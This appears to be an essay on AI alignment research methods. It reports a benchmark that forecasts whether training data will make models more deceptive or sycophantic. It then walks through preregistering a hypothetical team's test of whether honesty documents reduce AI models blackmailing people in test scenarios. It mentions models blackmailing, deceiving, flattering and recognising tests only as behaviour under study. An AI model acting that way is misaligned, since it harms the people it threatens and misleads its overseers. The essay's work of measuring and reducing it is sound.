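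*Alignment Forecasting*, published by Chen Yueh-Han, Lee and colleagues in September 2026, presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions. Each asks whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster can see the training data but not the trained model. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures.

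Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Claude Fable 5 was right 51% of the time on a test set balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. A fluent explanation of why some data made a model worse is therefore weak evidence that the explainer could have predicted it.

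A more structured method did better. One model rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and a simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the failure was and how the model being trained had behaved beforehand. The method reached 0.80, even though the test used stronger models and different datasets from those used to fit the formula. Its Brier score was 0.134. The failure appeared in about 22% of test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17.

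That is real predictive skill, but the blackmail team could not rely on it. The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions and covers training on only 1,000 examples at a time. It also tests whether training makes a model worse, whereas the team wants to know whether its documents improve one. When Chen Yueh-Han, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to filter training data, misbehaviour on their multiple-choice tests fell in most cases, but the benefit in realistic conversations was too small to distinguish from noise.

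### A registration for the blackmail team

The team could register its final test in one paragraph:

> We have not yet trained any of the models for this test. We tried four data mixes and chose the fourth because it had the lowest blackmail score (10%, against 15% for the old model). We predict that models trained with its honesty documents will blackmail less than models trained without them. We will train 12 models of each kind, changing only the seed within each kind, and run each model once on 200 new scenarios from another group. Claude Haiku 4.5 will grade the emails using the attached instructions and count only explicit threats. If a transcript breaks off, we will grade what is there. We will compare the average rates for the two kinds of model with a two-sided t-test at the 5% level and give a 95% confidence interval. We will report results for all 24 models and treat any other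 analysis as exploratory.

Suppose the models trained with the documents blackmail in 13.1% of scenarios on average, and the models trained without them in 14.6%. With the noise assumed earlier, the confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 5.2 points to a rise of 2.2, which includes zero, so the registered test has not found an effect.

The team might now notice that blackmail fell sharply in the urgent scenarios, or that the difference becomes significant if the team counts hints or leaves out one odd model. It can report any of these results as exploratory. If it presented one as the planned test, anyone who read the registration could see the change. The registration would also stop the team from claiming afterwards that it had expected honesty to work only under time pressure.

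Even without preregistration, the 24 new models would show whether the result came from a lucky random seed. Preregistration is meant to make it harder for the team to leave out models whose results it doesn't like.

Even with this plan, the team would confirm its prediction if the fall came from calm prose, better recognition of tests, or a grader that misses polite threats. The form also cannot rule out that the team secretly trained similar models first.

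The test could also miss a real improvement. The team planned for a 5-point fall because that is what it saw when it picked the best mix, so the true effect is probably smaller. If the true fall is 2.5 points, a test with 12 models of each kind will miss it nearly three-quarters of the time. So the team should report the interval and not conclude from a null result that the documents do nothing.

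### Work that moves too fast to plan

Researchers in a tuning loop may object that they can't register experiments they haven't thought of yet. One of Hofman and colleagues' students worried that the form would have ruled out earlier work on how a type of language model behaves, then realised that the work was exploratory and did not need registering. Most of the blackmail team's work is also exploratory. The team can try 20 mixes, read transcripts and change its mind daily, then register only the final confirmatory run.

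Committing to a plan in advance may not make research less creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports more rigorous and found no difference in creativity.

For the earlier rounds, the team could keep a forecast log in which everyone writes down, before each result arrives, the probability that the new mix will beat the last one. These probabilities are more useful than a frozen written rationale, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents used, because the team can score them. Someone who says 80% every time and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Twenty rounds are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely, since someone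 guessing at random will be right at least 12 times about a quarter of the time. But the team could at least use the log to see how often it had expected the results it later found easy to explain.
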